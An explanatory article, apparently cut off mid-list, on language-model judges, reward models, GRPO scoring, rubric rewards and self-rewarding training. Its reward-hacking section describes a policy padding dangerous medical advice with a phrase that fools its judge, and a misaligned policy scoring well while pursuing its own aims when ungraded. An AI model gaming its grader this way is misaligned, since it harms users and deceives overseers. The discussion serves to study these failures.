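# Language-model judges and self-rewarding training as substitutes for human graders

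## What does a language-model judge replace?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to compare finished systems and to train models. In training, the judge does grading that people used to be paid to do, and its grades determine how the model changes.

People became involved in training language models because the first stage, pretraining, produces a model that is hard to use. Such a model continues text like the web pages it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the methods that follow pretraining, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The model continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a federal order on social services and a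 law against internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which had training beyond pretraining, answered in two sentences and stopped.

### Training from human feedback

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its standard form comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the older model GPT-3 in three steps.

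1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held some 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over a set of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one sitting produced a lot of data. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons, that is, a language model altered so that it gives a response a single number instead of writing text.
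3. On 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy (the model under training) wrote responses and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the policy so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

The second step has to get numbers out of choices, since a comparison records only which of two responses somebody preferred. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

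P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between them. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

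Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgments they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. The reward used to train the policy was therefore about as reliable a guide to one contractor's opinion as another contractor's opinion would have been. This was enough to improve the policy's responses, and contractors preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

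OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the model produced by the first step. The penalty was meant to limit over-optimization, in which the policy keeps raising its score after the score has stopped tracking what people want. Lambert says the reward in this kind of training is prone to over-optimization because it is a proxy at best.

### Tasks that a program can mark, and tasks that it cannot

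Some prompts have answers that a program can check, so they don't need a proxy for human opinion. For example, the sum of all prime numbers below 20 is 77. A few lines of code can extract the final number from a response, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. A program that decides correctness this way, without a language model, is called a rule-based checker. For software tasks, the checkers are unit tests, which run the policy's code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A function for Fibonacci numbers, for instance, should return 55 for the tenth. Training against such checkers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term in 2024, credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use it successfully, and says that most such set-ups don't use a learned reward model. A checker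 that compares only the final number still gives a reward of 1 to a response that reaches 77 through bad arithmetic.

A patient might write that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy when she stands up, and ask whether she should stop taking them. A program can't grade the reply by comparing strings. A good reply depends on what she has left out, how alarmed she ought to be and whether she will understand it, and two competent doctors might write quite different replies or disagree on the substance. Giving advice like this is a non-verifiable task, and so is creative writing. The boundary between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks is not perfectly sharp, since a program could check a dose mentioned in the reply against a table of safe limits, but the dose is a small part of what makes the advice good.

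A large share of ordinary use consists of requests with no single correct answer to check against. Ouyang and colleagues classified about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. These figures describe customers in 2022, and usage has changed since. Because so many requests were open-ended, a developer could not simply train a model on arithmetic problems and expect it to learn to give good advice.

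### From scores to a change in the policy

An algorithm has to turn the scores into changes in the policy, whatever their source. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the expected reward and counts a response as good if its reward exceeds the prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less of both. Most of the later experiments on judges use GRPO.

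GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison among siblings. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of a response = (its score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token of that response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on how much a single update can reward and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes small.

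Suppose the policy writes four replies to the dizzy patient and a grader scores them out of ten. Their mean score is 5. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 0 and 16, which average 6.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 6.5, or about 2.55.

| Reply | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explains the likely cause, tells her to call the prescriber, lists warning signs | 8 | +3 | +1.18 |
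| 2. Sound, but leaves out the warning signs | 6 | +1 | +0.39 |
| 3. Vague reassurance | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tells her to stop the tablets at once | 1 | −4 | −1.57 |

Some implementations divide the sum of squares by three instead of four before taking the square root, which shrinks the advantages to +1.02, +0.34, 0 and −1.36. According to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on this family of training objectives, the quality of the estimate depends partly on this choice of divisor, the group size and the variety of the scores.

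Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, a grader that is two points too generous to every reply does no harm. But if it gives all four replies the same score, it provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as scores of 9, 6, 6 and 3. Small differences, which may be noise, therefore change the policy as much as large ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert notes that this removes the extra weight from prompts with little spread, but also from hard prompts on which only one or two responses in the group succeed, and those may be the most instructive.

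### Where the judge comes in

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge by its inputs and outputs. The judge takes the text to grade, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one response alone, a pair or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result and, if the developer wants them, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. A reward model has to learn its standard from thousands of human comparisons, whereas the developer of a judge can write the standard down, in anything from one line of instructions to a long list of weighted criteria.

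A language-model judge can replace either the contractors or the reward model. In the first case, it picks the better response in each pair, and the developer fits a reward model to its choices in the usual way, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). In the second, it scores each response in a GRPO group directly.

The third step of InstructGPT used a reward model and no new human labels, but a reward model can become less reliable as training proceeds. It learned from responses that an earlier policy wrote, and the policy gradually starts writing responses unlike any in those comparisons. *DeepSeekMath* raises this concern and tests a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples. When people provide the labels for such retraining, the developer needs more work from contractors each round.

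Cost was the first reason human grading became a limit. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Reinforcement learning also needs many grades. DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 responses to each, so a single pass over them would require about 9.2 million scores.

Human grading is slow as well as expensive. Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These steps take too long to fit between one policy update and the next.

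Human graders also disagree with each other. The 72.6% agreement at OpenAI came from a screened and coached team, and Ouyang and colleagues considered it high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper that used labelers from Scale, found significant disagreement even between people who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

Expertise is even scarcer. A general contractor can tell which of two poems reads better, but may well not know whether dizziness from a new medication is a nuisance or an emergency. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem when it asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful. It dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A language-model judge has been trained on more medical text than most contractors have read, but only measurement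 can show whether it grades medical advice well.

Replacing human graders with a language model also changes the kind of error in the reward. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated data has low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many comparisons but bias doesn't, so a judge with a fixed weakness will show it in much the same way however many responses it grades. Training can find that weakness efficiently because it generates millions of responses and reinforces those that score best.

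### Reward hacking and misalignment

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure. Suppose reply 4, which told the patient to stop her tablets at once, opens with "This advice follows current clinical guidelines", and the judge gives higher marks to replies with such a sentence. The reply now gets 9 instead of 1. The group's mean rises from 5 to 7, and the four advantages become +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and +1.26. The update pushes the policy most strongly towards the dangerous reply. It also pushes the policy away from reply 2, whose score has not changed. Over enough prompts, the policy learns to write the sentence regardless of the advice that follows.

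This can happen without the policy wanting anything, and it can happen with human graders too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned that models have an incentive to exploit quirks in the way people label, and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it. Developers can also choose to reward something other than what they care about most. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, since that was what they really cared about.

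A misaligned policy pursues aims its developers did not intend, possibly while appearing to comply. Such a policy could earn high scores on every response a judge grades and still pursue its own aims where nobody is grading.

Developers have a commercial reason to fix a judge when its errors reach customers, because a medical assistant that scores well with its judge but serves patients badly is a bad product. Would the robustness needed to sell a good product also be enough against a capable policy that may be misaligned?

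## How does a judge turn a response into a reward?

GRPO needs one number for every response in a group, but a judge produces text. Developers have several designs for producing the number, which differ in what the judge reads, what it writes and how a program converts that text into a number. Some designs need one judge call per response, while others need hundreds per prompt.

### Scoring one response at a time

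In pointwise scoring, the judge reads the prompt and a single response and writes a grade on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the full prompt for Themis, a judge that Alibaba Cloud offers for evaluating other models. The prompt names the type of task, such as translation or creative writing, lists the criteria for that type in order of importance and describes each of five grades. For example, a 1 means significant flaws and a 4 means acceptable with a few minor issues. The judge picks the criteria that matter most for the response, grades the response on each and combines these grades into an overall grade. It must write the overall grade inside double square brackets so that code can find it. A developer can then use that number as the reward and discard the rest of the text.

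Whole-number grades are coarse. If a judge gives every competent reply a 4, the policy can't learn from those grades which reply is better. An early version of Themis gave 4s disproportionately often because about 56% of its training examples had that grade. After Hu and colleagues removed some of those examples, the judge's average distance from human grades fell from 1.07 points to 0.91.

A developer can get a finer number out of the same judge by using the expected score. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so at the place where the grade belongs, a program can read off how likely each grade is. The program multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results:

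expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Suppose the judge gives one reply a 10% probability of grade 3, 60% of grade 4 and 30% of grade 5. The expected score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. For another reply, the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the expected score is 3.8. The most likely grade is 4 in both cases, so the two replies would tie under the ordinary method.

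Breaking ties with an expected score, computed from the judge's token probabilities, is useful only if those probabilities track quality, since GRPO magnifies small differences in score. Some commercial interfaces don't provide token probabilities. A judge that has just written a long critique may also put nearly all its probability on one grade, so the expected score is close to a whole number anyway. Sampling several critiques and averaging their grades avoids these last two problems but takes several times as much compute.

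Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested a related use of probabilities and found a modest benefit. Their ordinary judge scored 67.0 overall on a set of benchmarks with one verdict per item. Eight votes per item raised the score to 67.6, and weighting the votes by token probability raised it to 68.1.

### Comparing responses in pairs

A pairwise judge reads the prompt and two responses and writes which one is better. To get a reward for each response, the developer can have the judge compare every response in the group with every other and then calculate win rates:

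win rate of a response = comparisons it wins / (group size − 1)

Suppose a pairwise judge compares the four replies to the dizzy patient and always prefers the thorough reply to the one without warning signs, that one to vague reassurance, and vague reassurance to the advice to stop the tablets at once. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With pointwise scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1, the dangerous reply had an advantage of −1.57 and the vague one had 0. Win rates record only the order, so they don't show that the last reply was much worse than the others. If all four replies were equally good, a pointwise judge could give them the same score, which would leave the policy unchanged. A pairwise judge would still have to pick winners, and GRPO would train the policy on those picks.

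A group of G responses contains G × (G − 1) / 2 pairs, so the number of judge calls grows with the square of the group size.

| Responses in the group | Pointwise calls | Pairwise calls | Pairwise calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

A single pass over DeepSeek's math questions would take about 290 million comparisons instead of 9.2 million scores, so researchers who use all-pairs comparison tend to keep the groups small. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, which required 600,000 comparisons. They used the results to pick the best and worst response to each prompt and trained on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one and doesn't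 need a numerical reward.

The table's last column is there because pairwise judges often favor a response for its position. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The model chose correctly 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other, but it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs. Swapping the responses changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs. A pointwise judge can't have this problem because it never sees two responses together, but it can give both the same score. When the same model graded one response at a time, it gave equal scores to 25.1% of pairs and ranked 42.9% correctly.

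### Reward models that write

The reward model behind InstructGPT was a language model that could no longer generate text. Two papers from 2024 restored that ability in generative reward models. Like the older kind, a generative reward model learns from labeled examples, but it gives its verdict as text and can reason first.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to read a problem and a proposed solution and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes", which is the expected score when "Yes" is worth 1 and "No" is worth 0. In a second version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution. Since a single check can contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them.

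The reward model was trained on checks written by a language model that was given a correct solution. Only checks that reached the right verdict were kept. The reward model itself was not given the correct solution during training or grading.

One test problem shows how writing out its reasoning can help a judge catch an error. A man subscribes to two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution gave the discounted price as $8 instead of $16 because it used $10 as the total for both services. A conventional reward model gave the solution a score of 0.999. The generative model recalculated the price, found the discrepancy and gave it 0.0015.

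Zhang and colleagues used the scores to select the best of several finished solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro to each problem in a grade-school test set, and the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. However, every task in the study had a known answer, and the researchers did not use the scores to train a policy. The result is good evidence that writing out a check helps a model find errors in arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that it helps a model grade advice, where there may be no step to recalculate.

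Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the idea to general preferences. Their model reads two responses and writes a token that stands for the better one, with or without reasoning first. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons. Before fine-tuning, reasoning raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons from 52% to 68%. Fine-tuning it on its own successful reasoning had almost no effect (67.4%). Using DPO to train it to prefer reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one raised accuracy to 73.9%, which only matched a conventional Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data. On material unlike the training data, however, Mahan and colleagues report that generative models did better by 10 to 45%. This should help as the policy's responses drift during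 training.

Mahan and colleagues also show how to get a reward from a pairwise verdict without comparing every pair. The judge compares each response with one fixed reference response, and p is the probability that it prefers the new one. Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards gives

reward = log(p / (1 − p))

The result is the new response's lead over the reference, in the same units as a reward model's scores. Scoring a group of 16 responses this way takes 16 calls, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. But the reward is very sensitive to probabilities near 0% or 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises it from 4.6 to 6.9, so a judge that is nearly always certain turns tiny differences in probability into large differences in reward.

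### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

If a developer already knows which of two replies to a dizzy patient is better, a program can check whether the judge picked it, even though no program can check the replies themselves. Judging is then a verifiable task, so the developer can train a reasoning judge with the methods that produced models such as DeepSeek's R1.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, came close to this with DPO. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 judgments by GPT-4o, keeping those that were correct in both orders. For harder items, which GPT-4o had judged incorrectly, they sampled several judgments from their own model and trained it to prefer the correct ones. The final model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known winner. After the imitation stage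 alone it scored 87.7, barely above the standard Qwen model of that size, which scored 87.0. As in the experiments by Mahan and colleagues, most of the improvement came from contrasting good judgments with bad ones rather than from copying good ones.

J1, from Meta, trains a judge with full reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 training pairs without any human preference labels. About 17,000 of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. To produce a worse response to these, they had a language model write a distorted version of the user's request and then answer that version. The other 5,000 prompts were math problems, where the worse response had a wrong final answer. The judge reasons about both responses and picks the better one. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, and GRPO updates the judge using these rewards. In a stricter version,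 the judge earns the 1 only if its verdict is correct in both orders of showing the two responses.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It grades each response separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward when the better response gets the higher grade, so nobody has to define what each grade means. In tests of 8-billion-parameter judges on pairs with one correct response, the pairwise judge with the stricter reward still changed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs when the order changed, while the pointwise judge gave tied grades on 9.4%. The pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 43.9% that the pairwise judge got right in both orders. The pointwise judge also used 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning at a time, against about 500 for the pairwise judge. Judging a group of 16 responses takes it roughly 6,000 tokens instead of 60,000, so it looks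 like the better choice for GRPO.

DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues developed at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, can read one response or several at once. It works in three steps:

1. It writes principles, that is, criteria suited to the prompt. For the dizzy patient, these might include urgency and clarity.
2. It writes a critique of each response in the light of those principles.
3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

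Liu and colleagues first trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on sampled judgments that ranked the best response first. They left out items the model always got right, because it had nothing to learn from them. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the best response received the highest score and −1 otherwise. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the first stage used about 1.27 million examples and the second 237,000, far more than the 22,000 used to train J1.

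The developer can make the reward more accurate by running DeepSeek-GRM several times. Each run produces different principles and therefore somewhat different scores, and the final reward is the sum of the scores. With 32 runs, the reward can range from 32 to 320, which makes ties rare. A second model with a smaller output, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, rates the runs, and only the 16 highest-rated runs count toward the sum. Across four sets of benchmarks, a single run averaged 69.9, 32 runs averaged 71.0, and 32 runs with filtering averaged 72.8, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o. A single run without the principles averaged 67.5.

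The next table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the better response, for three sets of response pairs. "Human preferences" and "correct answers" are the two halves of a benchmark called PPE. The first half contains choices made by users of a public chatbot site, and the second contains responses to questions with checkable answers.

| Judge | Human preferences | Correct answers | RewardBench |
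|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, before J1 training | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 |
| J1, 70 billion parameters | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 64.7 | 59.8 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filtering | 67.2 | 63.2 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special judge training | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
| Conventional reward model by Liu and colleagues | 68.3 | 66.7 | 81.7 |

J1's training added 7.2 points on questions with correct answers but only 0.4 on human preferences, where the conventional reward model, which writes no reasoning, scored highest. Whitehouse and colleagues say J1 is better than R1 on non-verifiable tasks, but their evidence is the safety and difficult-chat parts of RewardBench, and R1 is ahead on human preferences. Reasoning clearly helps a judge spot a wrong answer, but its benefit is small and inconsistent on human preferences, the benchmark closest to ordinary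 non-verifiable use. Synthetic training pairs may be part of the reason, since a response to a distorted request fails to address the original one, unlike subtly poor advice.

These figures also measure judges on fixed sets of responses. Liu and colleagues leave using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work. Later research has found limits even on fixed sets. *LongRM* (2025) reports that generative reward models that do well on short-context benchmarks such as RewardBench often fail when the context is long, and proposes a training strategy to correct this. A judge needs to handle long contexts if it has to read a whole medical record or a long coding session.

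### Marking against a rubric

Without a rubric, a pointwise judge may apply different criteria for a good response each time it scores one. A rubric fixes the criteria for each prompt in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, used rubrics as the reward for reinforcement learning in medicine and science.

Language models wrote most of the criteria. GPT-4o was given a reference answer for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, 7.5 on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science prompts. Each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall, where a pitfall is a common or dangerous mistake. For a prompt about a patient with severely acidic blood, one essential criterion is that the response recommends about 150 units of bicarbonate over the first four hours, which a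 judge can check without knowing much medicine.

During training, a small model from OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and c is the judge's mark. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrased each pitfall as something the response avoids, so that avoiding the mistake earns the points.

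A rubric for the dizzy patient might have weights of +5, +3, +2 and −4. The −4 is for a fault, so the formula counts it as 4 points for avoiding the fault, and the total is 14. Both replies in the table tell the patient to contact her prescriber, and both explain the likely cause, but neither lists the warning signs. Reply B also tells her to stop the tablets at once.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
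|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to contact the prescriber | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the likely cause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids telling her to stop the tablets at once | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Reward** | **14** | **11/14 = 0.79** | **7/14 = 0.50** |

If the developer left the −4 in the formula as a negative weight, the denominator would shrink to 6 and the rewards would be 7/6 and 3/6. GRPO would produce the same advantages even though the first reward is above 1, because its normalization cancels any shift or stretch applied to the whole group. The advantages would change with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

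The relative sizes of the weights matter in either case. A reply that meets the first three criteria but contains the fault earns 10/14. One that only tells the patient to contact her prescriber earns 9/14, including 4 points for avoiding the fault. Training would therefore favor a thorough reply with dangerous advice over a brief safe one. To prevent this, the fault would have to weigh more than 5, the combined weight of the two criteria that the brief reply misses. An empty reply earns 4/14 because it avoids the fault.

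Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response together with the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. It also takes only 16 verdicts per prompt, one for each response in their groups, whereas marking 7.5 criteria separately takes about 120, as many as comparing every pair of responses. However, nobody can see exactly how the judge arrived at its grade.

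The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 grades, implicit aggregation produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the final HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy learning what that particular judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond because its questions have known answers.

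A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer it is based on. The experiment uses 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
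| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from using either a reference answer or a rubric, and a rubric made from a reference answer adds about four points more. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, provided that the model had a good answer to work from. Weighting the rubric items seems to have contributed little. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls (the mistakes listed in the rubric) did not change it. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at guessing which mistakes to list because that requires predicting how a policy will fail.

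### Showing the judge a good answer

A developer who has a reference answer can show the judge that answer instead of a rubric. This makes the judge more like a rule-based checker, except that it compares meaning instead of strings. Shi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this with 11 judges on five sets of human-labeled pairs, using GPT-4o's answers as references.

With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human labels 72.3% of the time on average. A better prompt raised this to 73.7%. Earlier methods that included a reference but few instructions for using it reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Shi and colleagues wrote a prompt, RefEval, with instructions to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. With RefEval, agreement with the human labels reached 79.1%. The judges also agreed with each other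 more often, 81.4% of the time instead of 76.6%.

RefEval helped weak judges the most. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 60.1% with the basic prompt to 77.5%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 85.2% to 85.9%. A small judge may be unable to determine whether a claim is true, but it can often check whether the claim agrees with the text it is given.

Comparing a response with a reference works less well when good answers can differ. One doctor might tell the dizzy patient to stand up slowly and call the surgery in the morning, while another might first ask which tablets she takes. If the first reply is the reference, a judge that follows RefEval may mark down the second for its extra question. Hu and colleagues found signs of this with Themis. They measured its agreement with human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On their benchmark with carefully edited references, seeing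 the reference improved agreement by an average of 0.090 for closed-ended tasks, such as questions with a definite answer, and 0.007 for open-ended ones. On a second benchmark, references reduced agreement for role-playing but improved it for creative writing. A reference therefore helps most on tasks that are already close to verifiable.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses reference answers in reinforcement learning across a range of subjects. A generative judge compares the policy's response with a reference answer, and the judge's confidence in its verdict serves as the reward. Like the expected score, this gives partial credit in ambiguous cases.

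Shi and colleagues also used their judge for training, though with DPO. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 reference answers for about $40. The researchers trained two small models to imitate these references, then had each model judge pairs of its own responses, with or without the references. A stronger judge then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks of general requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

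| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then DPO, judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Then DPO, separate reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 70.0 and 74.1 when the judge had references and 65.1 and 71.8 when it did not. The references made the models' own judgments as effective as those of ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million preference pairs. However, the models achieved most of the gain over imitation even when they judged their own responses without references.

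## Can a model grade itself?

Shi and colleagues found that small models improved by training on their own judgments of their responses, even without reference answers. This can work because picking the best of several replies is easier than writing one that good every time. If a model answers the dizzy patient four times, some replies will be better than others, and if it picks well, training can make its usual reply as good as its occasional best. But if the model has wrongly learned that patients should stop their tablets at once, it may both write that advice and score it highly, and nothing outside the model corrects the error.

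### Critique and revision by written principles

Anthropic first used the idea to replace one kind of human label. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be less harmful without collecting any human judgments of harm for it. They wrote 16 short principles in ordinary English for each of two stages. The first stage produces better answers for a model to imitate:

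1. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harm. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommends an app.
2. A principle, drawn at random, tells the model to identify what is harmful about its answer. It writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer and now advises against the hack.
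4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until it has written four revisions.
5. Anthropic trains a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

Anthropic had a model critique and revise its own responses to about 183,000 prompts. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, but the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well, so most of the improvement in large models came from the instruction to rewrite.

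The second stage follows the recipe for InstructGPT, with a model in place of the contractors who judged harm:

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, a random principle and the two responses, labeled A and B. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label, so a comparison can count as 70% for A instead of an outright win.
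3. Anthropic fits a reward model to these comparisons and to about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the first-stage model against this reward model.

The feedback model was usually a pretrained model with no training as an assistant, so the policy did not strictly grade itself. In one variant, a helpful assistant reasoned before choosing. It usually stated its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave each response were close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the policy learned to write more extreme responses.

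In conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, crowdworkers found the policies trained this way less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for harm. However, the workers who supplied the older labels had probably rewarded evasive refusals, while those who judged the final models were told to prefer refusals that gave reasons. The policies trained on human labels were therefore trained to a standard that Anthropic had since abandoned. Written principles have the advantage that developers can change the standard without collecting new labels, but this doesn't mean that the feedback model recognized harm better than people did.

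Training for too long led to reward hacking. The policy became too harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" regardless of what they had asked. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the principles and using many instead of one.

They also set two conditions for relying on AI supervision as models improve: the supervisor must keep up with the policy's capability and stay aligned with the developer's goals. A model that grades itself partly meets the first condition, because the policy and the judge improve together. But if the policy drifts from the developer's goals, the judge may too.

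### Self-rewarding training as a loop

Constitutional AI still trained a separate reward model and then froze it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write responses and grade them, so that both abilities could improve during training. They started from Meta's Llama 2 70B and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. The first set contained 3,200 good answers. For the second, an early version of the model graded answers, and the researchers kept the 1,630 examples in which its grades matched the human rankings.

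After training on both sets, the model enters a loop:

1. **Generate prompts.** A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new user requests modeled on the human ones.
2. **Sample responses.** The model being trained writes four responses to each request.
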